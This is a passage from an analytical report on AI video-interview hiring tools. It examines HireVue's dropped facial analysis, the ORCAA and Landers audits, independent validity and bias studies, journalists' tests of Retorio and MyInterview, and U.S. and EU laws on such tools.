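A face score that barely predicts performance could produce a similar result without any overlap. If it correlated 0.05 with performance and not at all with the words score, it would receive 11 percent of the weight and add 0.25 percentage points to the variance explained. Zuloaga's post supports this explanation, since she wrote that in most jobs visual analysis had "far less correlation to job performance" than other parts of the assessment. An employer would drop the face score in either case, but a close copy of a useful score would contain real information about performance,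 while a score with a correlation of 0.05 would contain almost none.

The 4 percent figure is harder to interpret because its importance depends on what Zuloaga was measuring. The table shows what the correlation with performance would become under three definitions of the figure, if words alone gave a correlation of 0.40.

| Possible meaning | With a 0.25 percent contribution | With a 4 percent contribution |
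|---|---|---|
| Percentage points of variance explained | 0.403 | 0.447 |
| Share of the variance the full model explains | 0.401 | 0.408 |
| Increase in the correlation itself | 0.401 | 0.416 |

A company that hires thousands of sales staff might reasonably want to keep an increase from 0.40 to 0.447, but an increase to 0.408 would not justify much effort.

The two figures may also describe different models. Mondragon gave a maximum, whereas Zuloaga described most cases after a year or more of progress in language software. The white paper *HireVue's Assessment Science* (Leutner, Liff and colleagues, 2021) lists the percentage "impact" of different kinds of word on a model's performance, such as 1.8 percent for technical language and 0.2 percent for emotion words. If Zuloaga used the same measure for nonverbal data, her figure may be a share of the model, like Mondragon's, in which case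 the face's share had fallen sharply by 2021.

A feature that hardly changes average accuracy can still matter a great deal to some candidates. In the example with the closely matched scores, rankings based on words alone would correlate 0.99 with rankings based on words and face together, so most people would keep roughly the same place. But someone with partial facial paralysis might give an average answer and get a face score two standard deviations below average. Their combined score would be about half a standard deviation below average, which would put them at the 30th percentile instead of the 50th. HireVue's decision to withdraw facial analysis is easy to defend because the gain in accuracy was tiny and the harm fell mainly on people with unusual faces.

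HireVue could have made this comparison at any time after the product went on sale in 2014, by training one model with facial features and one without, then testing both on recordings not used in training. Its explanation implies that facial analysis improved predictions more when language software was worse, which is plausible, but the company has published no figures for those years. In 2017, Chen and colleagues found, using the speech recognition of the time, that facial measurements did not help predict raters' hiring judgments.

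### What ORCAA examined

HireVue announced the removal together with the results of ORCAA's audit. ORCAA is run by Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician and well-known critic of algorithmic decision-making. The audit covered one use of HireVue's pre-built assessments, for early-career candidates, including students recruited on campus.

ORCAA calls its method an extended conversation. It asked people with a stake in the software how the software could fail and what that would mean for them. These people included several teams at HireVue, a customer, an AI fairness researcher, and organisations representing neuro-atypical and minority candidates. One of the organisations was re:work, apparently the same Chicago nonprofit that screened its own applicants with HireVue. ORCAA and HireVue put the concerns on a grid, picked the most serious ones and listed actions to take.

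ORCAA also read HireVue's documents on how it built and tested its models, but it did not examine the code or the training data, according to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* Zuloaga told The Markup that HireVue had not restricted access and that ORCAA had chosen to focus on how the algorithm affected people.

ORCAA's main conclusion was that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". ORCAA considered validity only where it was relevant to fairness. It checked whether the software's scores matched those that trained reviewers would have given, or that candidates would have achieved in psychometric tests, and concluded that they did. It did not check whether candidates with high scores went on to do better work. It also left out HireVue's custom assessments, which depended most on criterion validity because they predict outcomes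 such as sales directly.

The audit found that HireVue's software set aside about 5 percent of videos for a human reviewer because they had too little content to score, and that the rate differed between ethnic groups. The main cause was very short answers, such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave more often. HireVue checked that its training data had enough short answers and then began to score them automatically, which closed the gap between groups in how often candidates went to a human reviewer.

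The change may not have helped these candidates. Software presumably gives a low score to someone who says "I don't know", while a human reviewer might have made allowances. ORCAA gives no figures on whether more or fewer of them got through afterward.

When ORCAA wrote its report, HireVue had compared the scores of native and non-native English speakers but had not yet looked at regional accents. HireVue had also found signs that some groups were more likely to give up partway through, which a comparison of final scores would miss. ORCAA listed what HireVue had done or planned to do about each concern and said it had relied on the company's own account.

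### A "representative" use case

In its press release, issued four weeks after ORCAA's report, HireVue described the audited assessment as "a representative use case". But ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall". It had encouraged HireVue to choose a challenging example, because hard cases teach more.

Zuloaga defended the wording to The Markup, saying that ORCAA had asked for a single use case and that the one they chose overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates take. That could be true. The employer in ORCAA's case automatically rejected the lowest scorers, but many others may have used the same questions and competencies without doing so. HireVue also stated in the release that the audit covered early-career hiring, and it kept the words "with regard to fairness and bias issues" in its quotation. But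 it left out the auditor's specific warning against treating the case as representative. Parker denied to VentureBeat that the company had mischaracterised the audit.

Alex Engler, who studied AI policy at the Brookings Institution, made the most detailed criticism. He argued that HireVue had used a narrow audit to suggest that all its assessments were unbiased, although ORCAA had not examined those that had drawn complaints. He could not quote the report to prove this, because HireVue let people download it only if they agreed not to share it. He concluded that the company seemed more interested in good publicity than in examining itself.

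Engler's *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, published by Brookings, compared this audit with one of Pymetrics, another company that sold hiring assessments. Researchers at Northeastern University examined seven Pymetrics models, some of which they picked at random, with access to data and source code. They didn't tell the company beforehand what they would examine, received their funding before delivering the results, and kept the right to publish. Pymetrics volunteered for the audit, so HireVue could have arranged a similar one. But the researchers mainly concluded that the modelling process met a legal standard for non-discrimination. Like ORCAA's finding, this doesn't establish that the scores predict performance.

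Engler also thought that the market rewards lenient auditors, because the company being audited pays them and they face no liability and little damage to their reputation if they miss discrimination. Financial auditors sometimes fail even though they risk both liability and damage to their reputation.

HireVue also has a good case. No law required an audit, and most companies did not have one. O'Neil told The Markup that she most often lost work because lawyers feared an audit would uncover a problem the company couldn't fix and could no longer claim not to know about. HireVue went ahead, chose an auditor known for criticising such software, and released a report that listed unsolved problems. Kahn thought other businesses should follow its example. Jacob Appel, ORCAA's chief strategist, told VentureBeat that complaints about how HireVue had released the results reflected the lack of any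 legal standard for audits.

Engler partly agrees that openness can backfire. He points to Amazon, which scrapped its hiring algorithm after finding that it was biased against women, but which people remember mainly for building it. Harsh criticism of HireVue may have led other vendors to avoid audits. But a misleading summary is also harmful, because customers who read only the press release would have thought that ORCAA had checked far more than it had.

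### What Landers examined

The psychologist Richard Landers examined whether HireVue's standard interviews and games met his profession's guidelines for hiring tests, including the evidence for their reliability and validity. HireVue published a summary of his audit dated October 2020.

Landers based his audit on 18 hours of meetings, interviews and reading. HireVue gave him 983 pages of documents, and he spent nine of the 18 hours reviewing material, about half a minute a page. He also took the assessments as an applicant would. He relied on HireVue's own analyses and warned that his conclusions were only as accurate as the information he received. HireVue saw a draft and suggested factual corrections.

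Landers rated HireVue's method of working out what a job requires as better than that of most similar companies, found no weakness that critically undermined its approach, and thought the evidence generally justified its claims. HireVue announced in a headline that the audit "affirms the scientific foundation" of its assessments. That summary is fairer than the one HireVue gave of ORCAA's work, but it leaves out Landers's reservations.

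The evidence on reliability was strong. The correlation between repeated assessments averaged 0.72, ranging from 0.51 to 0.82 for individual competencies. Landers also reports correlations by the time between assessments, which fell from 0.89 on the same day to 0.74 after 90 to 180 days. Oddly, even the lowest of these is higher than the overall average. HireVue may have combined the competencies differently in the two analyses.

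Landers was less satisfied with the human ratings HireVue used to train its models. HireVue reported agreement between evaluators as Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha ranged from 0.48 to 0.72 across competencies. At 0.48, the evaluators disagreed about half as much as they would have by rating at random. Landers called these values a bit lower than desirable and compared them with an average reliability of 0.84 for structured interviews in research by McDaniel and colleagues. He noted that the comparison may be unfair because HireVue's evaluators may have rated single answers instead of whole interviews.

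Landers found no significant adverse impact at HireVue's established pass mark, the 34th percentile, which lets about two thirds of candidates through. Adverse impact is less likely to appear when the pass mark is this low. In ordinary structured interviews, the gap of 0.23 standard deviations between white and Black candidates breaks the four-fifths rule when only the top tenth pass. If 66 percent of white candidates passed, the same gap would meet the rule, with Black candidates passing at about 0.87 times the white rate. HireVue adjusts its models to shrink such gaps, so its own results may also be good at a stricter pass mark. Landers recommended that HireVue check for adverse impact separately with each customer's applicants.

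### The evidence that scores predicted performance

Landers reports an average correlation of 0.47 between HireVue's scores and outcomes, across 20 studies with 83,569 people. The individual correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.63. The average is very high for an uncorrected correlation. According to Foster and colleagues, even the best tests rarely exceed 0.20 before correction for flaws in the data, and Sackett and colleagues put structured interviews at 0.42 after correction.

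The main problem is that nobody outside the company can tell what the scores were predicting. HireVue labelled the outcomes only with terms such as "job performance" or "turnover", and Landers complained that this was not enough detail. The October 2021 white paper gives more information about six studies, which may or may not be among the 20.

| Job | Outcome | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
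| Driver | Safety behaviour | 710 | 0.34 |
| Call centre sales | Sales | 404 | 0.25 |
| Shop sales | Still employed after a year | 696 | 0.29 |
| Technology sales | Sales | 380 | 0.42 |
| Flight attendant | Hiring outcome | 53,194 | 0.49 |
| Tutor | Clients' ratings | 6,345 | 0.35 |

The flight attendant study has the highest correlation and 86 percent of the people, but it measured whether applicants were hired, not how well they performed in the job. A score that predicts hiring decisions matches the judgment of recruiters, who may be wrong. If the recruiters could see the scores when they chose, the correlation would also be partly circular. Leutner and colleagues do not say whether the recruiters saw them.

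The six correlations, weighted by the number of people, average 0.47, the same as Landers reports. Without the study of flight attendants, the average falls to 0.34. If that study was among Landers's 20, it supplied 64 percent of the people, and the other 19 would have averaged about 0.43. Some of those 19 may also have used hiring, or a recruiter's rating of the interview, as the outcome.

An uncorrected correlation of 0.34 with sales, safety, retention and clients' ratings would still be very good, and these five studies are the best public evidence that HireVue's scores predicted anything about people's work. To rely on them, an employer would need to know whether HireVue calculated the correlations on recordings it had kept out of the training data. The white paper specifies this for the models' agreement with evaluators but not for these outcomes. Landers found that HireVue's documents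 on its games did not always separate the people used to build a score from those used to test it. An employer would also want to know how many studies HireVue ran in total, because six good results are less convincing if they were the best of 50.

Landers describes one attempt to measure HireVue's effect on a business. The study compared the sales of 470 staff at a cosmetics retailer in 2017, before the company adopted HireVue, with those of 1,084 staff in 2019, after it had. The average sale rose by 0.18 standard deviations and the number of items by 0.24. A difference of 0.18 means that the average person in the later group outsold about 57 percent of the earlier group. But the study did not control for other changes between the two years, and Landers suggested that a stronger economy could explain the increase. If some of the retailer's shops had kept the old hiring process over that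 period, HireVue could have compared their sales with those of the other shops.

None of this evidence shows the separate effect of facial data. Landers gives no separate results for it, and neither he nor Leutner and colleagues say which of the models in these studies used it. Even if every correlation is sound, the words alone could have produced all of them. Zuloaga's figures of 0.25 and 4 percent are therefore still the most direct public evidence of how much facial analysis contributed to HireVue's predictions. She gave them to a journalist a week after the company announced that it was dropping the technology.

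## What independent tests found

HireVue itself supplied the figures on how little facial analysis added to its predictions, and both of the auditors it hired relied on its documents. Outsiders could not inspect vendors' models, but they could test the approach. Psychologists built similar software and tried it on hundreds of people. Journalists ran altered recordings through commercial products, using only a handful of people.

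### Personality scores from mock interviews

The most thorough of these tests appeared in June 2021, seven years after HireVue began selling automated scores. *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* (Hickman, Bosch and colleagues, 2021) used mock interviews with 1,073 people in three groups. One group of 324 online workers talked about topics such as a personal experience or their dream job. A second group of 432 students answered three common questions, including one about a time they had shown leadership. A third group of 317 students answered five questions, each aimed at one of the five standard personality traits. For conscientiousness, they described how they had kept a long project on schedule.

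At least three observers with one or two hours of training watched each interview and rated the person's personality. Most participants also described their own personality in a questionnaire. Software transcribed the answers and measured the words, the voice, the position of the head and 19 facial action units. The researchers used raw facial movements instead of emotion labels such as "fear" because of criticisms by Barrett and colleagues. They then trained 30 models using a mixture of ridge regression and the lasso. For each trait in each group, one model predicted the questionnaire answers and another predicted the observers' ratings.

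The models barely predicted how people described themselves. The correlation between predictions and self-descriptions averaged 0.12 for people from the same group who were held out of training, and about 0.07 for people from the other groups. For conscientiousness, the correlations were 0.01 and 0.04. The models that predicted observers' ratings did much better, with average correlations of 0.40 within a group and 0.37 across groups.

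The table gives average correlations for each trait. The last three columns concern the models trained on observers' ratings.

| Trait | Self-ratings and observers | Model and observers, same group | Same model, two interviews | Different models, two interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Openness | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
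| Agreeableness | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| Emotional stability | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.05 |

The model did best on extraversion. In all three groups, its agreement with the observers' average rating exceeded the researchers' benchmark, the reliability of a single human rater. This makes sense because talkative people are easy to spot in an interview.

For conscientiousness, which matters more to employers, the model's scores followed the observers' ratings fairly well, but those ratings had almost no relation to how people described themselves. Either the ratings or the self-descriptions could be wrong. However, most of the evidence that conscientiousness predicts job performance comes from self-report questionnaires, so a vendor cannot use that evidence to support a score that barely agrees with their results.

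Employers often write their own interview questions, and some vendors score the answers with a model trained on answers to different questions. Hickman and colleagues knew of no earlier test of whether this works. In their own test, the average correlation fell only from 0.40 to 0.37 when a model scored people who had answered other questions, which supports the vendors' practice. Some models changed much more than the average. The correlation for the second group's agreeableness model fell from 0.44 to 0.28, while the correlation for its conscientiousness model rose from 0.41 to 0.52.

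The researchers acknowledge that a model can also transfer well because observers share the same stereotypes. If most people assume that someone who uses long words is well organised, the scores from a model trained on one set of raters will also match the next set's ratings. The number of long words was one of the few measurements that raised the conscientiousness score in all three groups.

Programs developed on other kinds of material had performed much worse. In *Validity Evidence for Off-the-Shelf Language-Based Personality Assessment Using Video Interviews*, Hickman, Tay and Woo (2019) applied a ready-made program developed on Twitter posts to what people said in recorded interviews. They found no evidence that its scores for extraversion or conscientiousness were valid, and the correlations for neuroticism were in the opposite direction from what they expected.

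The trait scores also overlapped. When the third group's models were applied to new people, their scores for different traits correlated about 0.39 with one another, slightly more than they correlated with observers' ratings of the same traits (0.36). Five scores from such a model would give an employer much less than five separate pieces of information.

### The same person, twice

To measure reliability, Hickman and colleagues had 99 more students answer the same six questions on two occasions, usually about 11 days apart. Scores from the models trained on observers' ratings correlated 0.50 on average between the two interviews. That is better than the 0.26 to 0.35 that earlier researchers found for human interviewers a year apart, but well below the 0.72 that Landers reported for HireVue. Scores on personality questionnaires correlate 0.63 to 0.83 over six years.

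If scores follow a bell curve and an employer selects the top tenth of candidates, a reliability of 0.50 means that only about 32 of every 100 people selected on one interview would be selected again on the other.

Some of this instability comes from the candidates, who may tell a different story or feel more relaxed the second time. The last column of the table points to a problem with the software. It compares the score one model gave a person in the first interview with the score a model trained on another group gave the same person in the second. For extraversion, the scores largely agreed. For emotional stability, the correlation was 0.05, so two products built the same way and sold under the same label could have given a candidate unrelated scores.

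A model can score people consistently without measuring the intended trait. One model trained on questionnaires scored agreeableness with a retest correlation of 0.85, higher than HireVue's average. But its scores correlated only 0.06 and 0.21 with those of the two other agreeableness models, and across all five traits, models trained on questionnaires hardly predicted the questionnaire answers of new people. The model was probably measuring something else that was consistent about each student, perhaps a way of speaking.

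### Grades and test scores

The study did not measure job performance. The closest substitute was the students' self-reported grades and American college admission test results. Hickman and colleagues checked whether models trained on observers' ratings in one group produced scores for another group that correlated with these academic results.

They calculated 100 such correlations, of which 26 were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about five, so the scores did contain some information. People who scored higher on conscientiousness tended to do better on the ACT, a general admission test, with correlations between 0.09 and 0.22. People who scored higher on agreeableness tended to do worse in mathematics, with correlations between −0.12 and −0.25. In the second group, the scores explained 6 to 7 percent of the variance in mathematics results beyond what the self-ratings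 and observers' ratings explained. In the third group, the gain was at most 4 percent and only marginally significant.

College grades are probably the best stand-in for performance at work, since they reflect years of effort on many tasks. None of the 20 correlations between the models' scores and college grades was significant, and they ranged from −0.05 to 0.11. The observers' own ratings of conscientiousness had correlated 0.15 and 0.19 with grades. That link was weak, and most of it seems to have been lost when the models were trained to copy such ratings.

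Hickman and colleagues regard the academic results as initial evidence that the scores reflect personality. That seems fair for extraversion and conscientiousness, but all the results dated from before the interviews, so the study did not test whether the scores predict later results. The researchers write that vendors need evidence about outcomes such as performance and turnover to justify using these scores in hiring. They also did not know whether candidates could fake a better score, since no job was at stake in the mock interviews.

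### What the face and voice added

In the models trained on observers' ratings, words received 80 to 87 percent of the total weight for agreeableness, emotional stability and openness. For conscientiousness, words received 54 percent, the voice 36 percent, and the face and head 9 percent. Only the extraversion models relied more on the voice (38 percent) than on words (34 percent), with 28 percent for the face and head. Four measurements raised the extraversion score in every group: the number of words, loudness, speaking rate, and how much smile intensity varied.

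Like HireVue's figure of 29 percent, these weights do not show how much the face added to accuracy. Words had 17.5 percent of the weight in the first group's extraversion model and 60 percent in the third's, yet both predicted extraversion well, which suggests that words, voice and face carry much of the same information.

In *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning*, Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021) directly compared models trained on words, on voice, on face and body movement, and on all three together. They collected mock interviews for a team leader's job from 733 people, mostly students, and at least three trained assistants rated how suitable each person was to hire. The researchers then selected 262 men and 262 women whose average ratings were almost identical, so that any gap between men's and women's scores from the software could not come from a gap in the ratings.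 Each model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

In the table, accuracy is the correlation between the model's ranking and the raters' ranking. The last column shows the result if an employer selects the top tenth.

| Input | Accuracy | Accuracy for women minus accuracy for men | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| Voice | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.87 |
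| Face and body | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| All three | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Adding the voice, face and body to the words raised the accuracy by 0.01, or about one percentage point of variance. Facial data had a good chance of improving the predictions, because the models were predicting the judgments of raters who had seen the faces. The accuracy gap between women and men more than doubled, and the adverse impact ratio fell below four fifths.

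The fall in the ratio is weaker evidence than the gap in accuracy. The top tenth of 524 people is only about 52, so the ratio varies a lot by chance. Choosing those 52 by lottery would give an average ratio of about 0.82, and a ratio below 0.8 nearly half the time, so 0.76 is close to what chance would produce. The 0.52 for face and body is harder to explain by chance, since it means selecting about 34 people of one gender and 18 of the other. Booth and colleagues repeated the training 100 times and got a ratio below 0.8 for face and body in 99 of them, but they used the same 524 people each time, so the repetitions do not rule out a chance pattern in that sample.

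The researchers also tried to remove the bias by repeatedly deleting the measurements that best revealed a person's gender, until a model could no longer tell men from women. The combined model's accuracy fell from 0.46 to 0.38, but it became equally accurate for both genders and its ratio rose to 0.87. The fairest combined model relied almost entirely on words. It kept about 3,760 of roughly 5,650 measurements of words, but only 8 of 125 for the voice and practically none of the 250 for the face and body.

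Booth and colleagues summarised each person's movements with simple statistics such as the median and the range, which discard the timing of expressions. Better methods could in principle extract more information from the face. But when Zhang and colleagues compared much newer models in 2026, combining all the channels again improved only negligibly on text alone.

Software also has trouble detecting how applicants feel about the interview. *Understanding Applicants' Reactions to Asynchronous Video Interviews through Self-Reports and Nonverbal Cues* (2020) compared people's behaviour on camera with what they later said about the platform. The correlations were weak, and models explained little of applicants' reactions. People who found the platform creepy thought they had performed worse, so the format may put uneasy applicants at a disadvantage even when their unease has nothing to do with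 the job.

More recent research has turned to cognitive ability. *Are Automated Video Interviews Smart Enough?* (Hickman, Tay and Woo, 2025) examined the reliability, validity and bias of ability scores drawn from recorded interviews. Such scores need to be compared with those of a simple model, because in the 2026 AVI Challenge Hung and colleagues' interview-based model did worse than a model given only a few background details.

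### Glasses, a headscarf and a bookshelf

Academic models may be worse than commercial ones, which often have far more training data. In February 2021 Bayerischer Rundfunk, Bavaria's public broadcaster, published an experiment with Retorio's software, a product that employers could buy. The journalists changed things that should have no bearing on personality and compared the scores. The table is based on Inverse's account, which describes the changes in words.

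| Change | Effect on the personality scores |
|---|---|
| A white actress put on glasses | Less conscientious |
| The same actress wore a headscarf | Much less neurotic |
| Journalists darkened a video of a Black woman | Less agreeable and more neurotic |
| An Asian man had a bookshelf or art behind him | Much more conscientious and less neurotic |
| Journalists altered the sound | Little change |

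Kühne, a member of the broadcaster's AI team, concludes in the presentation *Data Journalism & Algorithmic Accountability* that even small changes in the video setup can significantly affect the profile. Retorio's software was supposed to analyse the voice as well as the picture, but the picture mattered much more in these tests. In the study by Booth and colleagues, the picture was the least accurate source and had the largest gap between men and women.

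Retorio replied that its software took such factors into account "just like in a normal job interview". This defence has some merit, because Retorio claimed to measure how people come across, and a recruiter might well think that a man in front of a bookshelf seems more conscientious. If so, the software predicted the impression correctly. But the man had not become more conscientious between the two videos, so the score was not reliable. The defence also undermines Retorio's promise to correct recruiters' biases, because it implies that the software shares them.

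In MIT Technology Review's *We tested AI interview tools. Here's what we found* (2021), Retorio's co-founder Christoph Hohenberger said he did not know the details of the journalists' method, and that the software assisted people and was "not an automatic filter". At least one customer used it that way. Mark Gray, who recruited for two Danish companies, invited most candidates to a Retorio interview regardless of how they had come across in an earlier call, and treated the result as one of many pieces of information. But Retorio's founders had advertised that the software could assess a candidate without anyone watching the recording. Even a recruiter who does watch may give weight to a conscientiousness score without knowing that a bookshelf in the video helped produce it.

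According to Inverse, the experiment involved three people, too few to show how often a background changes a score or by how much on average. With only one person from each group, it cannot show that the software treats Black or Asian candidates differently from white ones. It also does not show that headscarves generally lower neuroticism scores.

Changing one feature of a video can show that the change affected the score, provided that everything else stayed the same. When the journalists darkened an existing video, only the brightness differed, so one recording was enough. An actress who puts on glasses and performs again will also change her expressions slightly, so her score might have changed even without the glasses. With a retest correlation of 0.50, the average that Hickman and colleagues found for their own models, two scores for the same person differ by more than one standard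 deviation about a third of the time. To attribute a change of that size to the glasses, the journalists would need several recordings with glasses and several without. But if scores varied that much without any deliberate change, that would be an equally serious problem for the product.

### Answers in German

For its own test, MIT Technology Review used two platforms to advertise a fake job as an office administrator and researcher. The reporters chose the traits they wanted in a candidate, and one of them, Hilke Schellmann, applied.

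Curious Thing interviewed her by telephone, so this test covered only speech. When she answered normally, the software gave her 8.5 out of 9 for competence in English. She then answered every question in German, by reading aloud from the German Wikipedia article on psychometrics, and the software gave her 6 out of 9 for English. She repeated this and got the same score.

Han Xu, the company's co-founder, replied that nobody had tested the system in German before, and called the result an extremely valuable data point. Applicants for an English-speaking job would rarely answer in German, so the result does not show how accurately the software ranks ordinary candidates. Still, an English test should detect when an answer is not in English, and the company could have checked this in an afternoon.

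Schellmann read out the same German article for MyInterview, which scored videos. The software produced a personality profile and rated her a 73 percent match for the job, which put her in the top half of the people the reporters had asked to apply. It also transcribed her German as English, beginning "So humidity is desk a beat-up". The reporters' article gives no MyInterview score for her in English, so it is unclear whether switching languages lowered her score.

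Clayton Donnelly, a psychologist working with MyInterview, said the algorithm had inferred her personality traits from her voice, not from the content of her answers. If that is right, the software was working as intended, which is more troubling than a transcription fault. In the study by Booth and colleagues, words predicted raters' judgments better than voice did. Words are also the part of an interview that candidates can prepare and that employers can defend as a basis for hiring. Fred Oswald, a psychologist at Rice University, told the magazine that intonation is not fair, reliable or valid evidence for hiring.

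A test with a single applicant cannot show how often such failures occur, but this one showed that MyInterview's software lacked a safeguard. It gave a percentage score to a transcript that made no sense, whereas HireVue's system, whatever its other weaknesses, set aside videos with too little content to score.

### A demonstration from Cambridge

In 2022 the public could try a similar experiment with the University of Cambridge's *Personality Machine*, a web page that scores a person's face for the five standard personality traits and highlights the parts of the face that influenced the result. Users can watch their scores change as they adjust the lighting, put on glasses or apply a filter. The university's researchers built the model themselves, so the page shows how such software can behave, not how any vendor's product does.

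In *Does AI Debias Recruitment?*, Drage and Mackereth (2022) studied statements about bias in the websites and white papers of Retorio, MyInterview and HireVue, but did not test the software. They argue that vendors treat race and gender as attributes a programmer can remove, when both shape how people speak, how they look on camera and how employers picture an ideal candidate.

Booth and colleagues' results support part of this argument, since making gender undetectable reduced accuracy and meant discarding nearly everything about the voice and face. But the resulting model was equally accurate for men and women, at least in that sample. Whether a company should prefer that model is a question of values as well as measurement, and Drage and Mackereth are right that advertisements promising to remove bias tend to leave that question out.

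### Testing stability systematically

Rhea and colleagues (2022) turned the journalists' approach into a formal method, which they called a stability audit. The auditor picks a change that should not matter by the vendor's own account, such as the file format of a CV, then submits each person's material in both versions and compares the scores. They applied the method to Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that inferred personality from text such as CVs and social media profiles, not from video. Crystal often gave the same CV different scores as a PDF and as plain text.

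A correlation between the paired scores shows whether candidates stay in the same order, but an auditor also needs to check whether the average moves and how far individual scores move. If every PDF scored ten points lower than the same CV in plain text, the correlation would not reveal it, because the order within each format would not change. In a real applicant pool, where some people send PDFs and others paste in text, that difference would affect who got an interview.

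Even when scores from two formats correlate highly, many people's results can depend on chance. If the correlation is 0.8 and the employer selects the top tenth, about 44 of every 100 people selected under one format would be rejected under the other.

Outsiders can use this method without access to the vendor's code or information about who later did well in the job. It would work equally well for video, using the same recordings with different backgrounds. With many people, it can estimate how large and how common the changes in score are, which the journalists' tests could not. But it can only rule a product out, because a score can be reliable without being valid.

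## What the law now forbids or requires

Legislators acted before most of these tests appeared. Illinois adopted the first law on AI in video interviews in August 2019, and other states, New York City and the European Union followed. Some rules require candidates' consent, others require a comparison of results between groups, and a few forbid the analysis altogether. Hardly any require a vendor to show that its scores predict how well people do their jobs.

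| Law | Main demand | In force since | Does it stop a tool that predicts nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois biometric privacy act | Written consent | 2008 | No |
| Illinois video interview act | Notice and consent | January 2020 | No |
| Maryland facial recognition law | Signed consent | October 2020 | No |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Published comparison of groups | July 2023 | No |
| California employment rules | No unjustified disadvantage to a group | October 2025 | Only if it disadvantages a group |
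| Illinois Human Rights Act amendments | Notice, no discriminatory effect | January 2026 | Only if it disadvantages a group |
| Massachusetts lie-detector law | Ban on lie-detector tests | Before 2014 | Only if it judges honesty |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Ban on inferring emotions at work | February 2025 | Only if it infers emotions from face or voice |

### Consent and notice

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act applies to jobs based in the state. Under *820 ILCS 42/5*, an employer must tell applicants before the interview that AI may analyse the video, explain how the AI works and what general types of characteristics it uses, and get their consent. An earlier version on the Illinois General Assembly's website covered only analysis of "facial expressions". The final wording is broader, so the act still applied to HireVue's assessments after the company gave up facial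 analysis, as its software kept scoring what people said in the videos. But the final text also dropped the earlier requirements for written notice and an information sheet.

Jaime Andrade, a state representative who co-sponsored the act, told The Washington Post he was worried that accents and cultural differences would distort the results. He also feared that employers would not consider people who refused the assessment. The act doesn't prevent this, since employers need not offer any other kind of interview. HireVue said it supported the measure, which would have placed little burden on it because a vendor can truthfully explain that its software looks at smiles and word choice without saying whether either has anything to do with the job.

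In 2021 the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 102-0047* added a reporting requirement for employers that rely solely on AI analysis of a video to decide who gets an in-person interview. They must report the race and ethnicity of the applicants who do and don't get one, and the state must then check the figures for racial bias. According to the Illinois Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity's *2024 Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act Report* (2025), no employer submitted data for the year to November 2024. In letters in June 2023 and June 2024, the department had told legislators that no employer submitted data for the two previous years either.

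Perhaps no employer in Illinois relied solely on AI, or perhaps some did but did not disclose it. The word "solely" also leaves a loophole. In the arrangement ORCAA audited, a person looked at candidates with middling scores, so the employer could argue that it did not rely solely on AI.

Maryland's law, in force since October 2020, forbids employers from using a facial recognition service to create a template of an applicant's face during an interview unless the applicant signs a waiver. A Maryland legislative committee received The Washington Post's article on HireVue as testimony in March 2020, but the law may not cover the software the article described. The law defines a facial recognition service as technology used to recognise or persistently track individuals, and HireVue always maintained that it did not identify anyone.

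A similar argument failed in Illinois. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to get written consent before it collects someone's face geometry or voiceprint, and people can sue for damages if it doesn't. Six applicants sued HireVue. Their complaint, *Deyerler v. HireVue, Inc*, cited the company's figure that the face accounted for 29 percent of a score. HireVue answered that nine of the ten interviews at issue had collected no visual data (Bloomberg Law, *HireVue Attempts to Escape Biometrics Suit Over AI Interviews*, 2022), which is plausible because most of its customers bought only the video platform.

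HireVue also argued that a facial scan is not a biometric identifier unless someone uses it to identify a person. In February 2024 Judge Jeremy Daniel rejected this, because the biometric act lists face geometry without mentioning its purpose. He also rejected the argument that the video interview act had displaced the biometric act for recorded interviews, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Deyerler v. HireVue Expands Biometric Privacy Law to AI Video Interview Platform*. HireVue won on the claim that it had profited from biometric data, because the plaintiffs had alleged only that it sold software, as Bloomberg Law's *HireVue Stuck With Proposed Illinois Biometric Data Class Action* (2024) explains.

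The case ended without a verdict. According to Bloomberg Law's *Job Seekers Drop HireVue Lawsuit Over Biometric Data Collection* (2026), the judge refused another request to dismiss it in late 2025, and two months later the three remaining applicants and HireVue jointly asked to end it. Joint dismissals often follow a private settlement. The case was about consent, and an employer that collects a signature from every applicant before scanning their faces can comply with the act even if the resulting score has no validity.

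### What a New York bias audit calculates

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

For a tool that gives scores, Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* (2023) sets out the calculation:

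1. Find the median score of all applicants.
2. For each group, find the share of people who score above that median. This is the group's scoring rate.
3. Divide each group's scoring rate by the highest group's rate. The result is the group's impact ratio.

The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, and may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. If the tool selects people instead of scoring them, the auditor uses selection rates.

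Suppose a vendor ignores the videos and gives each of 1,000 applicants a random number between 0 and 100. The results might look like this:

| Group | Applicants | Above the median | Scoring rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 600 | 304 | 0.507 | 1.00 |
| Women | 400 | 196 | 0.490 | 0.97 |

With groups of this size, the chance that either ratio would fall below the usual benchmark of 0.8 is less than one in a thousand. The audit includes no information about anyone's work, so it could not show that the scores are random.

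For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published under the law up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Most used real applicants' data, but 16 percent of the reports used test data, which the rules allow when there is too little real data. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the audit gave no information about the tool.

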